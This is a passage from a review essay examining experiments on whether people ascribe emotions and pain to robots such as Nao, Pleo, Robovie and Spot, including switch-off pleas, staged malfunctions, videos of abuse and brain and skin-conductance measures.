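| After a businesslike interaction | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The plea delayed people more when it came from the businesslike robot than from the chatty one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if human-like behaviour strengthens an inclination to ascribe feelings. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from the businesslike robot clashed with the impression people had already formed of it, and that they needed time to make sense of it. If so, people hesitated more from surprise than from pity.

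They had not predicted this result and came up with that explanation after seeing it. The times in this group also varied widely (standard deviation 15.4 seconds), so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference. The times exclude everyone who left the robot on, who were presumably the most reluctant.

Nao's plea combined a request with a display of fear, and people may have responded to either. Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who left the robot on why they had done so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for the robot because of its fears, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two were curious whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by its behaviour.

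One man wrote that "Fear is a strong emotion" and that a good person would not want to make anyone experience it. This is about as close as anyone in these experiments came to ascribing an emotion to a robot. He wrote it some minutes after his decision, when he had had time to remember that Nao is a machine. If he meant it literally, reflection did not stop him from ascribing fear to the robot. But he may have been describing what moved him when he decided, rather than what he believed when he wrote.

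### A name and a history

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) tested whether people would hesitate to strike a much simpler robot if they knew something about it. Each of the 101 participants watched a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy, and was free to stop at any time. The experimenter then moved the toy onto a board with a hidden magnet to keep it still, handed the participant a mallet and told them to strike it.

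Some participants had seen the toy scuttle about, and others had seen it motionless. Some had also read a story about it. In one version, the toy was "Frank", who was friendly and easily distracted, liked the colour red and had been excited since playing with some other bugs. In another, it was "this object", which had been around the lab for a few months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly since.

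People hesitated for 5.4 seconds on average if they had read about Frank, 6.1 seconds if they had read about the nameless object, and 3.5 seconds if they had read nothing. The effects of both stories were barely statistically significant, and only because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The effect came mostly from the motionless toys, for which a story raised the average from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. For toys that people had seen moving, the difference was small and not significant.

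These results fit poorly with the AGENCY model, which counts distinctive motion as a cue. Movement by itself had no significant effect, but a one-paragraph story did. A defender of the model could say that a Hexbug's scuttling is too simple to count as distinctive motion, or that the toy was no longer moving when people had to hit it. Darling and colleagues suggest two other reasons: some participants disliked bugs, and the stories may have led people to expect more than the moving toy could do.

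Giving the toy a name as well as a story didn't make people hesitate any more than the story alone. In the interview *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots* (Lalji, 2015), Darling says that naming the toy Frank and giving it a backstory had a "huge effect" on people with high empathy. In the experiment, the correlation between empathic concern and hesitation was moderate (0.37) for motionless toys with a story.

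The study's most useful result is still the link between empathy and hesitation. A questionnaire measured participants' empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. Those who scored in the upper half hesitated for 6.4 seconds on average, and those in the lower half for 3.6 seconds. Darling and colleagues argue that if people had hesitated only because they thought the robot was valuable, their compassion should have made no difference. This is reasonable, though compassionate people may also worry more about breaking someone else's property. The tendency to identify with fictional characters was not related to hesitation, which is weak evidence against the idea that people were playing along with a story.

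However, this empathy need not involve ascribing any feeling to the robot. One participant wrote of having "sympathy with him" because they too had been at the lab for only a few months, a reason unrelated to pain. The closest thing to a mention of pain is in the instructions for timing hesitation. If participants asked a question because they had misheard, the clock restarted after the answer, but a question like "Will it hurt him?" counted as hesitation. The paper doesn't report how many people, if any, asked such a question. It also doesn't report how many refused to strike, although it counted each refusal in the averages as one second more than the longest hesitation.

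### Children who kicked a robot

Children's behaviour in an Osaka shopping centre gives some reason to doubt the adult studies' assumption that a person who ascribes pain to a robot will be slower to hurt it. IEET's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes how researchers sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around the building. When someone blocked its way, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it went in the opposite direction. Some children kept blocking it, and some insulted, kicked or punched it.

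Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had abused a robot. They counted any "infringements on roles robots play" as abuse (quoted in Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots*, 2015), and chose children whose abuse was serious and included physical contact. Over 13 days they obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine. Most of the children considered the robot human-like, and most had abused it because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed it. About half thought it could perceive what they were doing.

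Business Insider's *Japanese researchers watch as a gang of children beats up their robot* makes a stronger claim, that half of the children believed their actions were "stressful or painful" for the robot. A child might think the robot perceived a kick without thinking the kick hurt it. But the interviews covered whether the robot would suffer, so the stronger claim may also be accurate. If it is, about a dozen children ascribed something like pain to the robot and had kicked it anyway.

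The researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so their answers don't show whether children who left it alone would have ascribed more or less pain to it. A six-year-old whom an adult has just caught kicking a robot may also give the answer the adult seems to want when asked whether the kick hurt the robot.

Even so, the children's curiosity suggests that responsiveness can encourage abuse. A robot that asks you to move and then turns away is more fun to torment than an object that doesn't respond. The children who liked making Pleo scream seem to have enjoyed it for a similar reason. If responsive behaviour makes some people gentle and others rough, we can't use gentleness to measure how it affects the emotions and pain people ascribe to robots.

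### What a pause can mean

The adults' decisions look less puzzling beside what the experimenters asked them to do.

| Experiment | What the experimenter asked for | Did the experimenter insist? | People who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that says the shocks hurt | Shocks up to 450 volts | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| Microbug | Hit it until it is dead | Yes | 25 of 25 |
| iCat, begging | Switch it off | No | 38 of 38 |
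| Nao, silent | Switch it off if you like | No | 41 of 42 |
| Nao, objecting | Switch it off if you like | No | 30 of 43 |

Nobody pressed the people who switched off iCat, so an insistent experimenter cannot fully explain why people comply. But these people had read from the start that they would have to switch the robot off, while the people with Nao were told that they could if they wanted to. This difference may explain why 13 people left Nao on and nobody left iCat on, although the two robots also begged in different words.

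The offer to switch Nao off was itself ambiguous. When Horstmann and colleagues asked participants whether it had seemed more like a request (1) or a free choice (5), the average answer was 2.9. Many people therefore probably thought that the experimenter wanted Nao off, and when Nao objected, they faced conflicting requests from the experimenter and the robot. People habitually do what they are asked, and the media equation predicts that they will extend such habits to machines without thinking about it. So a person could leave Nao on out of habit, without being inclined to think that it was afraid.

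People may also have worried about how they looked to others. The participants with Nao knew they were being filmed, and the students with the hammer had an experimenter beside them. Being watched seems to have mattered in Osaka, where the researchers programmed the robot to move toward taller people when it was among children. According to Improbable Research, this reduced the abuse. The robot may have been safer because adults got in the way, but children also behave better in front of adults. Someone who hesitates before smashing a toy called Frank may likewise be thinking about what smashing it readily would suggest about them.

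The length of some delays is another reason not to treat them as a direct sign of the low road. People with the helpful, agreeable iCat took over half a minute on average to switch it off, which is more than enough time to recall that machines don't feel. If an inclination to ascribe feelings delayed them, it must have persisted after they recalled this, which fits the parallel-competitive version of the two-process explanation better than the default-interventionist one. They may equally have spent the time deliberating or listening to the robot beg.

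Most people did not seem very troubled. On a scale from 1 to 101, the participants with Nao rated the ease of their decision at 75 on average and their scruples about switching the robot off at 39. The ratings for scruples varied widely, so a minority may have had strong scruples while many had almost none.

Having Nao make the same request for a practical reason would help separate these explanations. It could say, "Please do not switch me off, I am still saving your answers." If about as many people left it on as when it said it was scared, they would probably be responding to the request or worrying about doing something wrong. If far fewer did, the display of fear must have mattered, and the experimenter could then ask people straight away whether they had thought Nao was afraid. Horstmann and colleagues also propose comparing a robot with an ordinary device that doesn't interact with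 people, and taking bodily or brain measurements while people choose.

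## What people say about robots they have met, compared with robots they read about or watch

Most people who read about the robot Jimmy denied that he felt pain, while some people who had met the robot Nao left it switched on because they felt sorry for it. Meeting a robot may make people more likely to ascribe feelings to it, but a fair comparison needs the same robot behaviour and the same question for both groups. That question must be about the robot's feelings, because people can pity a robot more when it is in the room without thinking that it feels more.

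### The same robot on a table and on a screen

Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues met the first of these conditions in their 2015 paper, *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* Each participant played Sudoku with the robot Nao while a hidden operator controlled its speech and gestures. Nao made small talk, for example about the weather or the participant's studies. After five minutes it began to twitch, stutter and repeat itself, and these faults slowly got worse. About 20 minutes in, Nao said it had a computer virus and was worried that a repair would erase its memory. If participants wanted to fetch the researcher, Nao asked them not to. A few minutes later the researcher came in anyway, acting bored, and pretended to press a reset button on Nao's head. Nao then introduced itself again in a different voice and asked for the participant's name.

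Twelve people did this with the physical robot. Another 14 saw a 3D animation of Nao on a computer screen, and 13 saw the animation superimposed on live video of the table in front of them. The same commands controlled all three versions, so their movements, voice and faults were the same. While the robot was resetting, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt each of 24 emotions, such as "sympathetic", "troubled" and "warm". The researchers added up the ratings to get a total between 24 and 120.

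The average total was 66 for the physical robot, 56 for the superimposed one and 55 for the one on the screen. That is about 2.8 points per emotion for the physical robot and 2.3 for the simulations, so people reported fairly mild feelings even when Nao was in front of them. The average was also 55 in a version where nothing went wrong with the physical robot, so people who saw a simulated Nao lose its memory reported about as much emotion as people who played an uneventful game with a real one.

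The result depends on very few people. The figures for the physical robot (12 people, a mean of 66 and a standard error of 4.55) are identical in the two comparisons, which suggests that the same 12 participants were used in both. If they were unusually sympathetic, both differences are too large. The simulated robots also looked smaller and didn't make the gear noise that Nao did, although Seo and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference.

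Participants rated only their own emotions, so the totals don't show whether anyone thought Nao was afraid. A person might have felt troubled because the robot behaved strangely or because the researcher seemed callous.

Other comparisons of physical and virtual robots have the same limitation. In *What makes people empathize with an emotional robot?* (2013), participants empathized more with a physically embodied robot than with a disembodied one. In *Are physically embodied social agents better than disembodied social agents?*, Lee, Jung and colleagues tested 32 people and found that a physical body increased the agent's social presence, roughly the sense of being with another social being. People also evaluated the agent more favourably when it had a body.

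Jamy Li's 2015 survey, *The Benefit of Being Physically Present*, covered 33 experimental works. Li concluded that robots were more persuasive, and that people saw them more positively, in the room than on a screen. People responded much the same to a real robot shown on video as to an animated character, which suggests that the robot's presence in the room matters, not just whether it has a physical body. However, Seo and colleagues cite some experiments that found little difference between real and simulated robots, and others that supported using video in place of a live robot.

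These results make it plausible that people respond more strongly to a robot in the room, which is part of what Fiala, Arico and Nichols assume when they prefer evidence from real robots. But empathy, social presence, liking and persuasion are different from ascribing feelings to a robot, and people may find a robot more persuasive without thinking it more capable of suffering.

### Students who heard Nao say it was afraid

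Gena, Manini and colleagues (2023), in *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?*, adapted this scenario and asked 32 master's students in computing subjects, aged 22 to 25, what Nao could feel. Nao helped each student with a crossword, giving clues and compliments. With 16 of them, it appeared to malfunction after five minutes. It moved its arms and legs in agitation, crawled and made a gorilla's cry. It said "I am afraid" and begged the student not to tell the programmer, who would erase its memories to remove a virus. The other 16 finished the game without this staged malfunction.

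Afterwards the students answered 25 questions about Nao's capacities by choosing "a lot", "a little" or "not at all".

| Students who said that Nao could, at least a little ... | After the malfunction | After the ordinary game |
|---|---|---|
| be scared | 12 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| be happy | 13 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| be sad | 11 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| be angry | 10 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| feel hot or cold | 6 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

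On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score for the emotion questions was 5.75 after the malfunction and 2.87 after the ordinary game. Gena and colleagues found a significant difference for only this one of the five groups of questions. Half of the students who saw the malfunction said that Nao could be scared "a lot". They were studying computing and presumably knew that Nao was running a program, so ignorance of how robots work does not explain their answers well. Their answers are also hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone who has time to reflect will revert to believing that robots have no emotions.

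The questionnaire didn't ask about pain. Its closest questions were about feeling hot or cold, which are also bodily sensations. The malfunction made students readier to ascribe emotions to Nao but didn't change their answers to these questions. Of the 16 students who saw the malfunction, 15 said Nao can "feel", but that word seems to be a mistranslation of "hear", which the paper uses elsewhere for the same item.

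The AGENCY model doesn't predict this split. If classing Nao as an agent inclines people to ascribe all sorts of mental states to it, the malfunction should have affected both kinds of answer or neither. Most of these students ascribed fear to Nao, although the common belief about robots rules out emotion as well as pain. This weakens the defence that reflection stopped them from ascribing sensations, perhaps because, as students of computing, they assumed that Nao has no temperature sensors. The view that people judge a robot's states by their function explains the split somewhat better. Nao's fear had a cause and a purpose in the story, because it explained why Nao wanted to hide its virus, while heat and cold had no part in it.

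The students who played the ordinary game met Nao in a place with a weak internet connection, which made it slow to answer. Six of them reported a malfunction, and one complained that Nao "did not listen to what I was saying". These problems may have lowered their ratings and so inflated the difference between the groups. The answer options may also have encouraged students to ascribe states to Nao, since two of the three meant that Nao had the state, and "a little" is easy to concede.

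The researchers also asked directly whether Nao "seemed" capable of feeling emotions. Twelve of the 16 students who saw the malfunction said yes, compared with 6 of the 16 who didn't. Gena and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.03), but an exact test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.07. Because the question asked how Nao seemed, students who said yes may have meant only that it imitated emotions convincingly.

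Gena and colleagues suggest that empathy for Nao may be connected with the mental states people ascribe to it. The students who saw the malfunction scored lower than those who did not on a scale of how readily they are affected by other people's emotions, so they were not more empathic by temperament. But the malfunction could have caused both their empathy and their ascriptions without either leading to the other. The evidence that they empathized with Nao is also fairly weak. When asked what they had felt during the malfunction, 11 students gave usable answers, most of which mentioned fear or sadness. Some of them worried that Nao would get damaged or fall down, a concern anyone might have for expensive equipment.

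### When the robot seems content

Meeting a robot does not make people ascribe every emotion to it. In Ren and Belpaeme (2024), *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, 38 people played a game in which each click inflated a balloon and earned a little money, but they lost the money if the balloon burst. A Nao robot urged them to take more risks. In one condition, it invited them to shake its hand, give it a high-five or touch its head. In another, they held it on their laps, and in a third, they didn't touch it.

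After their first session with Nao, participants rated its state on a five-point scale. The averages were 3.6 for happy, 3.7 for wanting to be touched and 3.7 for wanting to communicate, but 1.5 for sad and 1.3 for angry. Participants who had shaken Nao's hand or touched its head gave higher ratings for wanting to be touched than those in either other condition.

These ratings match how Nao behaved. It was cheerful and encouraging, and it asked some people to touch it. Participants may have been reporting the emotion Nao displayed rather than one they thought it had, and Ren and Belpaeme's references to its perceived emotional state require no more than that. If the ratings are ascriptions, they suggest that a robot's presence does not simply increase how much feeling people see in it, since participants didn't think Nao was sad when it gave them no reason to. The researchers didn't ask about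 pain, but even if they had, we would have learned little from low ratings about whether people tend to ascribe pain to a robot that seems hurt, because Nao gave no sign of being in pain.

In all three experiments, Nao's lines came from a script or a hidden operator. A robot that uses a language model could answer unexpected questions about its fear, which might make it seem more responsive. It might also say, if asked, that it has no feelings. Either could change people's answers considerably, so the results with Nao may not apply to such robots.

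### Children who saw Robovie put in a closet

In a 2012 study, "Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now", Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. An experimenter then interrupted a game during Robovie's turn and put it into a closet, despite its objections. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said Robovie had feelings. They also thought it deserved fair treatment and that people should not harm it psychologically. But they did not think it had a right to liberty, and they accepted that people could buy and sell it.

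The 15-year-olds credited Robovie with less of a mental and social life than the younger children did. This could be because children are inclined to ascribe feelings to robots and gradually come to believe that machines cannot feel. But older children may also be better at telling performed feelings from real ones, or may know more about robots, and neither explanation requires them to suppress an inclination.

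The interview lasted about 50 minutes, so the children's answers were not snap reactions. However, an adult who asks a child at length about a robot's feelings may give the impression that it has some. The children had also just seen Robovie object to being put in the closet, and Kahn and colleagues had no comparison group that watched the same scene on video or saw Robovie go in without objecting. The study is good evidence that children can sincerely say a robot has feelings after meeting it, but it doesn't show how much the meeting contributed.

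### Unfair treatment that the robot cannot experience

Adults may also think that people can treat a robot unfairly, even if they don't think the robot feels mistreated. Gary (2014), in *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, ran four studies at the University of Washington on whether adults credit Robovie for its part in a creative task. In the first, 24 adults worked with Robovie for about half an hour, and an interviewer then asked them about credit and fairness. The other three used videos of a person working with Robovie. Adults gave Robovie credit in all four studies.

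The fourth study produced the most relevant result. In interviews after a seven-minute video, 48 adults said that Robovie could be in an unfair situation but could not experience unfairness. They were judging a filmed robot, so the result does not show what people say after meeting one.

The answers "unfair" and "cannot experience it" are compatible. We can treat someone unfairly without their knowledge, for instance by leaving their name off a paper, and a person might think of Robovie in the same way. Participants in the other experiments often say that it is wrong to mistreat a robot, but they don't necessarily mean that the robot suffers. Gary suggests that social robots may belong to a new category of beings, which people reason about differently from familiar agents. If so, the two answers could express one settled view about an unusual kind of thing rather than come from two conflicting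 processes.

Gary also told half of the viewers that Robovie generated its own behaviour and the other half that someone controlled it remotely. The first group was significantly more willing to say that Robovie could be in an unfair situation. They also credited it with more psychological agency, as did viewers told the same in two larger studies of 80 and 240 people. In the largest study, which described the sources of Robovie's speech, movement and gaze separately, the difference depended on whether viewers were told it produced its own speech. Viewers' beliefs about the robot therefore changed their answers even though its appearance and behaviour stayed the same.

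In another experiment from *What makes people empathize with an emotional robot?*, believing that a hidden person was behind the robot had the opposite effect on empathy. Gena and colleagues describe how children taught a task to Mung, a simple robot with a body and two eyes, and gave it electric shocks when it made mistakes. As the voltage rose, more bruises appeared on Mung's body and changed from blue to red. For some children the robot conveyed a remote person's emotions, and for others it expressed its own. The children empathized more with the robot when it conveyed a person's emotions.

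Both results make sense if people consider who is acting or feeling. A remote-controlled robot deserves less credit because someone else did the work, but it deserves more sympathy for its bruises if someone else is upset. The children's empathy may even have been for that person rather than for Mung. Mung is one of the few physical robots in these experiments that showed signs of injury, but the reported result is again about empathy, not whether the children thought the shocks hurt the robot.

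### Kicked robots on video

When Boston Dynamics released clips in 2015 of people kicking its dog-like robot Spot, viewers protested. One wrote "Poor Spot!" on Twitter, and the animal rights organisation PETA said that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate. In *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) tested what viewers ascribe to the robots in clips like these. They showed 160 people one of five online videos each. Four showed Spot or the humanoid robot Atlas, either showing off its abilities or being attacked by a person, for example with a hockey stick. The fifth showed a Roomba at work.

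Küster and colleagues asked viewers directly whether the robot could feel pain. On a seven-point scale, the average answer was 1.75 for Spot and 1.50 for Atlas, lower than the 2.54 that readers had given Jimmy. The answers about Spot had a standard deviation of 1.51, so at least a few viewers must have answered 5 or more, although most must have chosen answers at or near the bottom of the scale.

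Küster and colleagues had expected higher ratings for the robots under attack, because earlier work had found that people ascribe more of a mind to robots, and even to corpses, when someone deliberately harms them. They found no such overall effect on ratings of pain, emotion and other capacities, although the averages were low enough to leave plenty of room for an increase. Viewers even rated Spot as less conscious when a person was interfering with it. The researchers think this is because the other clip showed Spot opening a door, which was unexpectedly human-like.

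Viewers said Atlas deserved more compassion and protection when the video showed someone hitting it. They also thought harming Atlas was somewhat more wrong than harming Spot, although they had rated Atlas as less conscious. So people can feel compassion for a robot without thinking it has much of a mind. That compassion may also explain the protests of 2015, even if few viewers thought Spot was in pain.

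The clips are not a strong test of whether human-like cues make people ascribe pain to robots. They show two robots coping with engineering tests, and neither robot begs for mercy as Nao did or can respond to the viewer. The ratings might have been higher if Spot had yelped each time someone kicked it.

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* reports what viewers wrote in their own words about similar scenes. Each of the 201 participants watched one of three clips, each about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person broke the legs of a spider-like robot one by one. In the second, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a robot made by the company Unitree. Viewers rated the spider as the least human-like and reported less anger after watching it (3.04) than after watching the two-legged robot (4.19) or the Unitree (4.12).

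Some viewers of the spider robot saw no problem, because it "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal." Another wrote that the robot had no feelings but that the clip "made me feel a bit sad for some reason." This viewer described their own sadness, not a temptation to think that the robot was suffering. A viewer of the two-legged robot came closer to describing an inclination they had to resist, writing that it was difficult "not to think of the robot as a living creature."

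Viewers directed much of their anger at the people in the clips, calling them cruel and worrying that someone who bullies a robot would also bully a person. A viewer can condemn a bully and still be sure that the robot feels nothing, so higher ratings for anger don't show that people ascribed more pain to the human-like robots. The type of abuse also differed from robot to robot, which may explain some of the difference in anger. The paper also describes the Unitree robot as a humanoid in some places and as an animal-like robot with four legs in others, which makes the effect of a human-like body even harder to isolate.

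### Robots that people live with

Most live encounters lasted less than half an hour, and few participants had met the robot before. In the malfunction experiment, only one student in eight had interacted with Nao before. The findings therefore concern first impressions, which may depend heavily on the robot's novelty. The research on Roomba owners in *You, Robot* is appealing partly because owners live with their machines for months or years.

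That research is more about people's attachment to robots than about the feelings they ascribe to them. Seo and colleagues cite a well-known 2007 study, *My Roomba Is Rambo*, as evidence that people get attached to robots and feel bad if something happens to them. To support the AGENCY model, researchers would have to ask owners whether a Roomba minds getting stuck under a sofa, and compare their answers with those of people who have only seen one in a shop.

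Küster and colleagues could have asked something similar, because some of their participants watched a Roomba, but they left the Roomba out of their analysis of ascribed mental states. They report that it was the most familiar of the three robots, and that people who watched it felt less discomfort about robots and were less optimistic about AI than people who watched Spot or Atlas. They think discomfort may fade as people get used to a machine. But feeling discomfort about robots is different from ascribing feelings to them, and the Roomba also looks much less like an animal or a person than Spot or Atlas does.

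Long exposure to a robot could lead people to ascribe more feeling to it or less. Owners may grow fonder of it and increasingly speak of it as a companion. They may also notice that it keeps doing the same few things, and come to see it as just a machine. If the inclination to ascribe feelings is as automatic as the AGENCY model implies, it should persist despite some of this learning, much as the lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. If people ascribe feelings to a robot because they aren't sure what it can do, they should do so less once they find out.

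Seo and colleagues recommend studying how empathy changes over longer relationships, but advise against erasing a long-term companion robot's memory to see how its owner reacts. Researchers could instead ask owners the same questions at intervals, without tampering with the robots.

### Who has asked about pain

Researchers could use Nao's malfunction to test directly whether meeting a robot in person affects what people ascribe to it. Some participants would meet Nao, others would watch a recording or read a description, and all would say whether Nao was afraid. Researchers could also add an accident, such as Nao trapping its hand and crying out, and ask whether Nao felt pain.

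None of the studies in the table below makes this comparison. Gena and colleagues cite a review which found that experimenters typically show people an image or a text instead of a robot. The pain ratings here also come from people who read about a robot or watched one. Apart from the interviews with the children who had kicked a robot in Osaka, we have little evidence of what people say about the pain of a robot they have met.

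| Study | Medium | Cue | What the researchers asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma and Machery (Jimmy) | Written description | Electric shock | Did the robot feel pain? | 2.54 out of 7 |
| Küster and colleagues | Video | Dog-like or humanoid robot, with or without an attack | Can it feel pain? | Spot 1.75 and Atlas 1.50 out of 7 |
| *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* | Video | Three robot bodies, all under attack | How angry and guilty do you feel? What do you think of the abuse? | Least anger for the spider; some viewers said it can't feel pain |
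| Gary, fourth study | Video | Robot that works with a person | Can its situation be unfair? Can it experience unfairness? | Yes to the first, no to the second |
| Seo and colleagues | Live robot or simulation | Fear of losing its memory | How strongly do you feel 24 emotions? | Live 66, simulations 56 and 55 out of 120 |
| Gena and colleagues | Live | Fear of losing its memory | Can it be scared? | 12 of 16 said yes, or 5 of 16 without the malfunction |
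| Ren and Belpaeme | Live | Encouragement and touch | Is it happy, sad or angry? | 3.6, 1.5 and 1.3 out of 5 |
| Kahn and colleagues | Live, with children | Objects to going into a closet | Does it have feelings? | Most said yes |

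## What brain, body and association measures show

A questionnaire may miss some inclinations to ascribe emotions or pain to robots, so some researchers measure reactions that people can't easily control, such as sweating, brain activity and how fast they sort words. These reactions can show that seeing a robot come to harm affects people. It is harder to show that people were inclined to think the robot was in pain, because many other things can cause the same reactions.

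### A toy dinosaur under torture

Skin conductance is a common measure of physiological arousal because people sweat slightly when something arouses them, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. It measures how strongly a person is reacting, but not whether they feel fear, pity, disgust or amusement.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, measured people's arousal while they watched a video of Pleo, the toy dinosaur from Darling's workshop, being treated kindly and another of it being tortured. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the 40 viewers heard Pleo purr and babble when shown affection, and cry and choke when abused. They were more aroused during the torture video. Afterwards they reported more negative and fewer positive feelings, and expressed empathic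 concern for the robot.

The soundtrack makes the arousal hard to interpret, because crying and choking are unpleasant to hear and might well cause arousal even without the picture.

Viewers who had played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand reacted no differently from those who had never seen it. The AGENCY model counts contingent interaction as a cue, so one might have expected stronger reactions from people to whom Pleo had responded. However, everyone saw Pleo's face and heard it respond to the person in the video, which may have been enough. Ten minutes is also short compared with the 45 that people in Geneva spent with their Pleos.

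The same group published a study in 2014 that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the brain's blood supply. Active regions receive more oxygen-rich blood over the next few seconds, so the scans show fairly well where activity changed but not exactly when. IEEE Spectrum's *Brain Scans Show Humans Feel for Robots* reports that 14 volunteers watched videos of people treating a woman in a green T-shirt, a green box or Pleo with affection or violence. The box is a useful comparison because watching someone attack any object may be unpleasant, even if nobody thinks the object can feel.

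Later papers give conflicting accounts of the results:

- Manzi, Di Dio and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Activate Me?*, report that areas involved in sharing emotion responded no differently to violence against a human and violence against a robot.
- Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, report significantly more activity for violence against a human in the right limbic system, a set of regions involved in emotion.
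- Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, mention a difference in their introduction, but say in their discussion that there was none.

Violence against the woman and against Pleo may have activated many of the same brain regions, some of them more strongly for the woman. That would explain why some writers stress the similarity and others the difference, but a claim of "no difference" would still be wrong. In any case, 14 volunteers are too few to establish that the responses were equal.

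### Reacting to harm without ascribing pain

Even if the brain responded identically to violence against the woman and the robot, this would not show that viewers ascribed pain to the robot, because the brain regions involved have several functions. Manzi and colleagues note that part of the insula, a region often linked to empathy for pain, responds to the style of an action, such as whether it is rude or gentle. The insula could therefore respond more to a video of torture than to one of hugging because viewers noticed the rough handling.

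How much a reaction tells us about ascription depends on how often people have the same reaction without ascribing anything. Bayes' theorem makes this exact:

odds of ascription after seeing the reaction = odds before × P(reaction | ascription) / P(reaction | no ascription)

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a particular viewer is inclined to ascribe pain to Pleo. Suppose also that 80% of viewers with this inclination sweat more during the torture video, but so do 60% of those without it, because of the noises. If the viewer sweats more, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8/0.6, or 0.33, which is a probability of only 25%. If just 10% of viewers without the inclination sweated more, the same reaction would raise the probability to 67%. These figures are invented, and no study of robots has established the real ones.

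People may often react to robots without ascribing feelings to them. *Beyond Explicit Acknowledgment* (Gigandet and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people's skin conductance rose when they touched a humanoid robot's "intimate" areas. Presumably few of them thought the robot minded. They were breaking a social rule, or at least felt as if they were.

Researchers' definitions sometimes obscure the difference between reacting to a robot and ascribing feelings to it. Chin, Haring and Kim (2023), in *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, define empathy toward robots as the capacity to perceive them "as if they have mental and emotional states". On this definition, evidence of empathy is also evidence of something close to ascription. But the studies they review measured brain activity, concern and hesitation, all of which a person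 can show while being sure the robot feels nothing.

### Cut fingers

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp and tracks changes in brain activity to within a few milliseconds. Because a single recording contains a lot of unrelated activity, researchers show many pictures of the same kind and average the voltages. The resulting wave is called an event-related potential. One part of it, the P3, is a positive peak that begins roughly a third of a second after the picture appears. In earlier studies, the P3 was larger when people saw someone in a painful situation than when they saw someone in a harmless one.

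Suzuki and colleagues tested whether the P3 also responds to a robot's injury. They showed 15 students, 12 of them men, 56 photographs of a human or robot hand. The painful pictures showed, for example, a knife cutting a finger, and the matching harmless ones showed the knife a short distance away. The researchers recorded the P3 while each student saw every picture eight times and occasionally judged whether a picture was painful.

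Between 350 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, painful pictures produced a larger P3 than harmless ones when they showed human hands (p = 0.018), but not when they showed robot hands (p = 0.381). Between 500 and 650 milliseconds, painful pictures produced a larger P3 for both kinds of hand. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that people empathize with robots much as they do with humans, but that the process is weaker at first for robots.

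The evidence for that initial weakness is only suggestive. Two effects of about the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, so finding a significant effect for one hand and not the other doesn't show that the effects differ. The relevant test is the interaction, which compares the two effects directly. It gave p = 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers urge caution about it.

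The later similarity between the responses to the human and robot hands also doesn't show that viewers ascribed pain to the robot. Suzuki and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fan and Han (2008), who compared photographs with cartoon pictures of people in pain. An early part of the brain's response was weaker for cartoons, but the late part, which includes the P3, did not depend on how realistic the picture was. Since nobody thinks a drawing of a hand is in pain, a robot hand can also produce the late response without anyone ascribing pain to the robot. The viewer may only have recognised that the picture showed an injury.

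The students also saw the hands from a first-person perspective, as if looking down at their own. A knife entering a finger in that position could be disturbing because it looks like a threat to the viewer. The robot hand had the same basic shape as a human one, so seeing a knife enter it could have disturbed them for the same reason.

If the two-process explanation is right, responses to robots and humans should start out alike and later diverge, because the low road quickly treats a robot like any other agent and the high road then corrects this response. In this experiment, the responses seemed to differ at first and then become alike. The brain responded even earlier, between 190 and 250 milliseconds, to cuts on both kinds of hand, which might be a sign of the low road. But Suzuki and colleagues say this result conflicts with earlier findings about human pain, so it is hard to know what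 it reflects. All of these responses occurred in well under a second, probably too soon for the slow reasoning that the high road is supposed to involve.

After the recording, the students rated how much pain the owner of each hand supposedly felt, on a scale from 0 to about 100. The cuts raised these ratings more for human hands than for robot hands. The ratings therefore differed more clearly between human and robot hands than the late P3 did. This could be because people are inclined to ascribe pain to robots and their answers partly conceal it, or because the P3 responds to depicted injury while the ratings reflect what people believe about robots.

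### Needles in robot faces

Chin and colleagues used near-infrared spectroscopy, in which a cap shines light through the skull and detects how much returns. Blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the method tracks roughly the same changes as fMRI. People can wear the cap while sitting at a desk, but the light reaches only the outer part of the brain. The researchers measured only the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which is involved in working out other people's thoughts and controlling one's own emotions.

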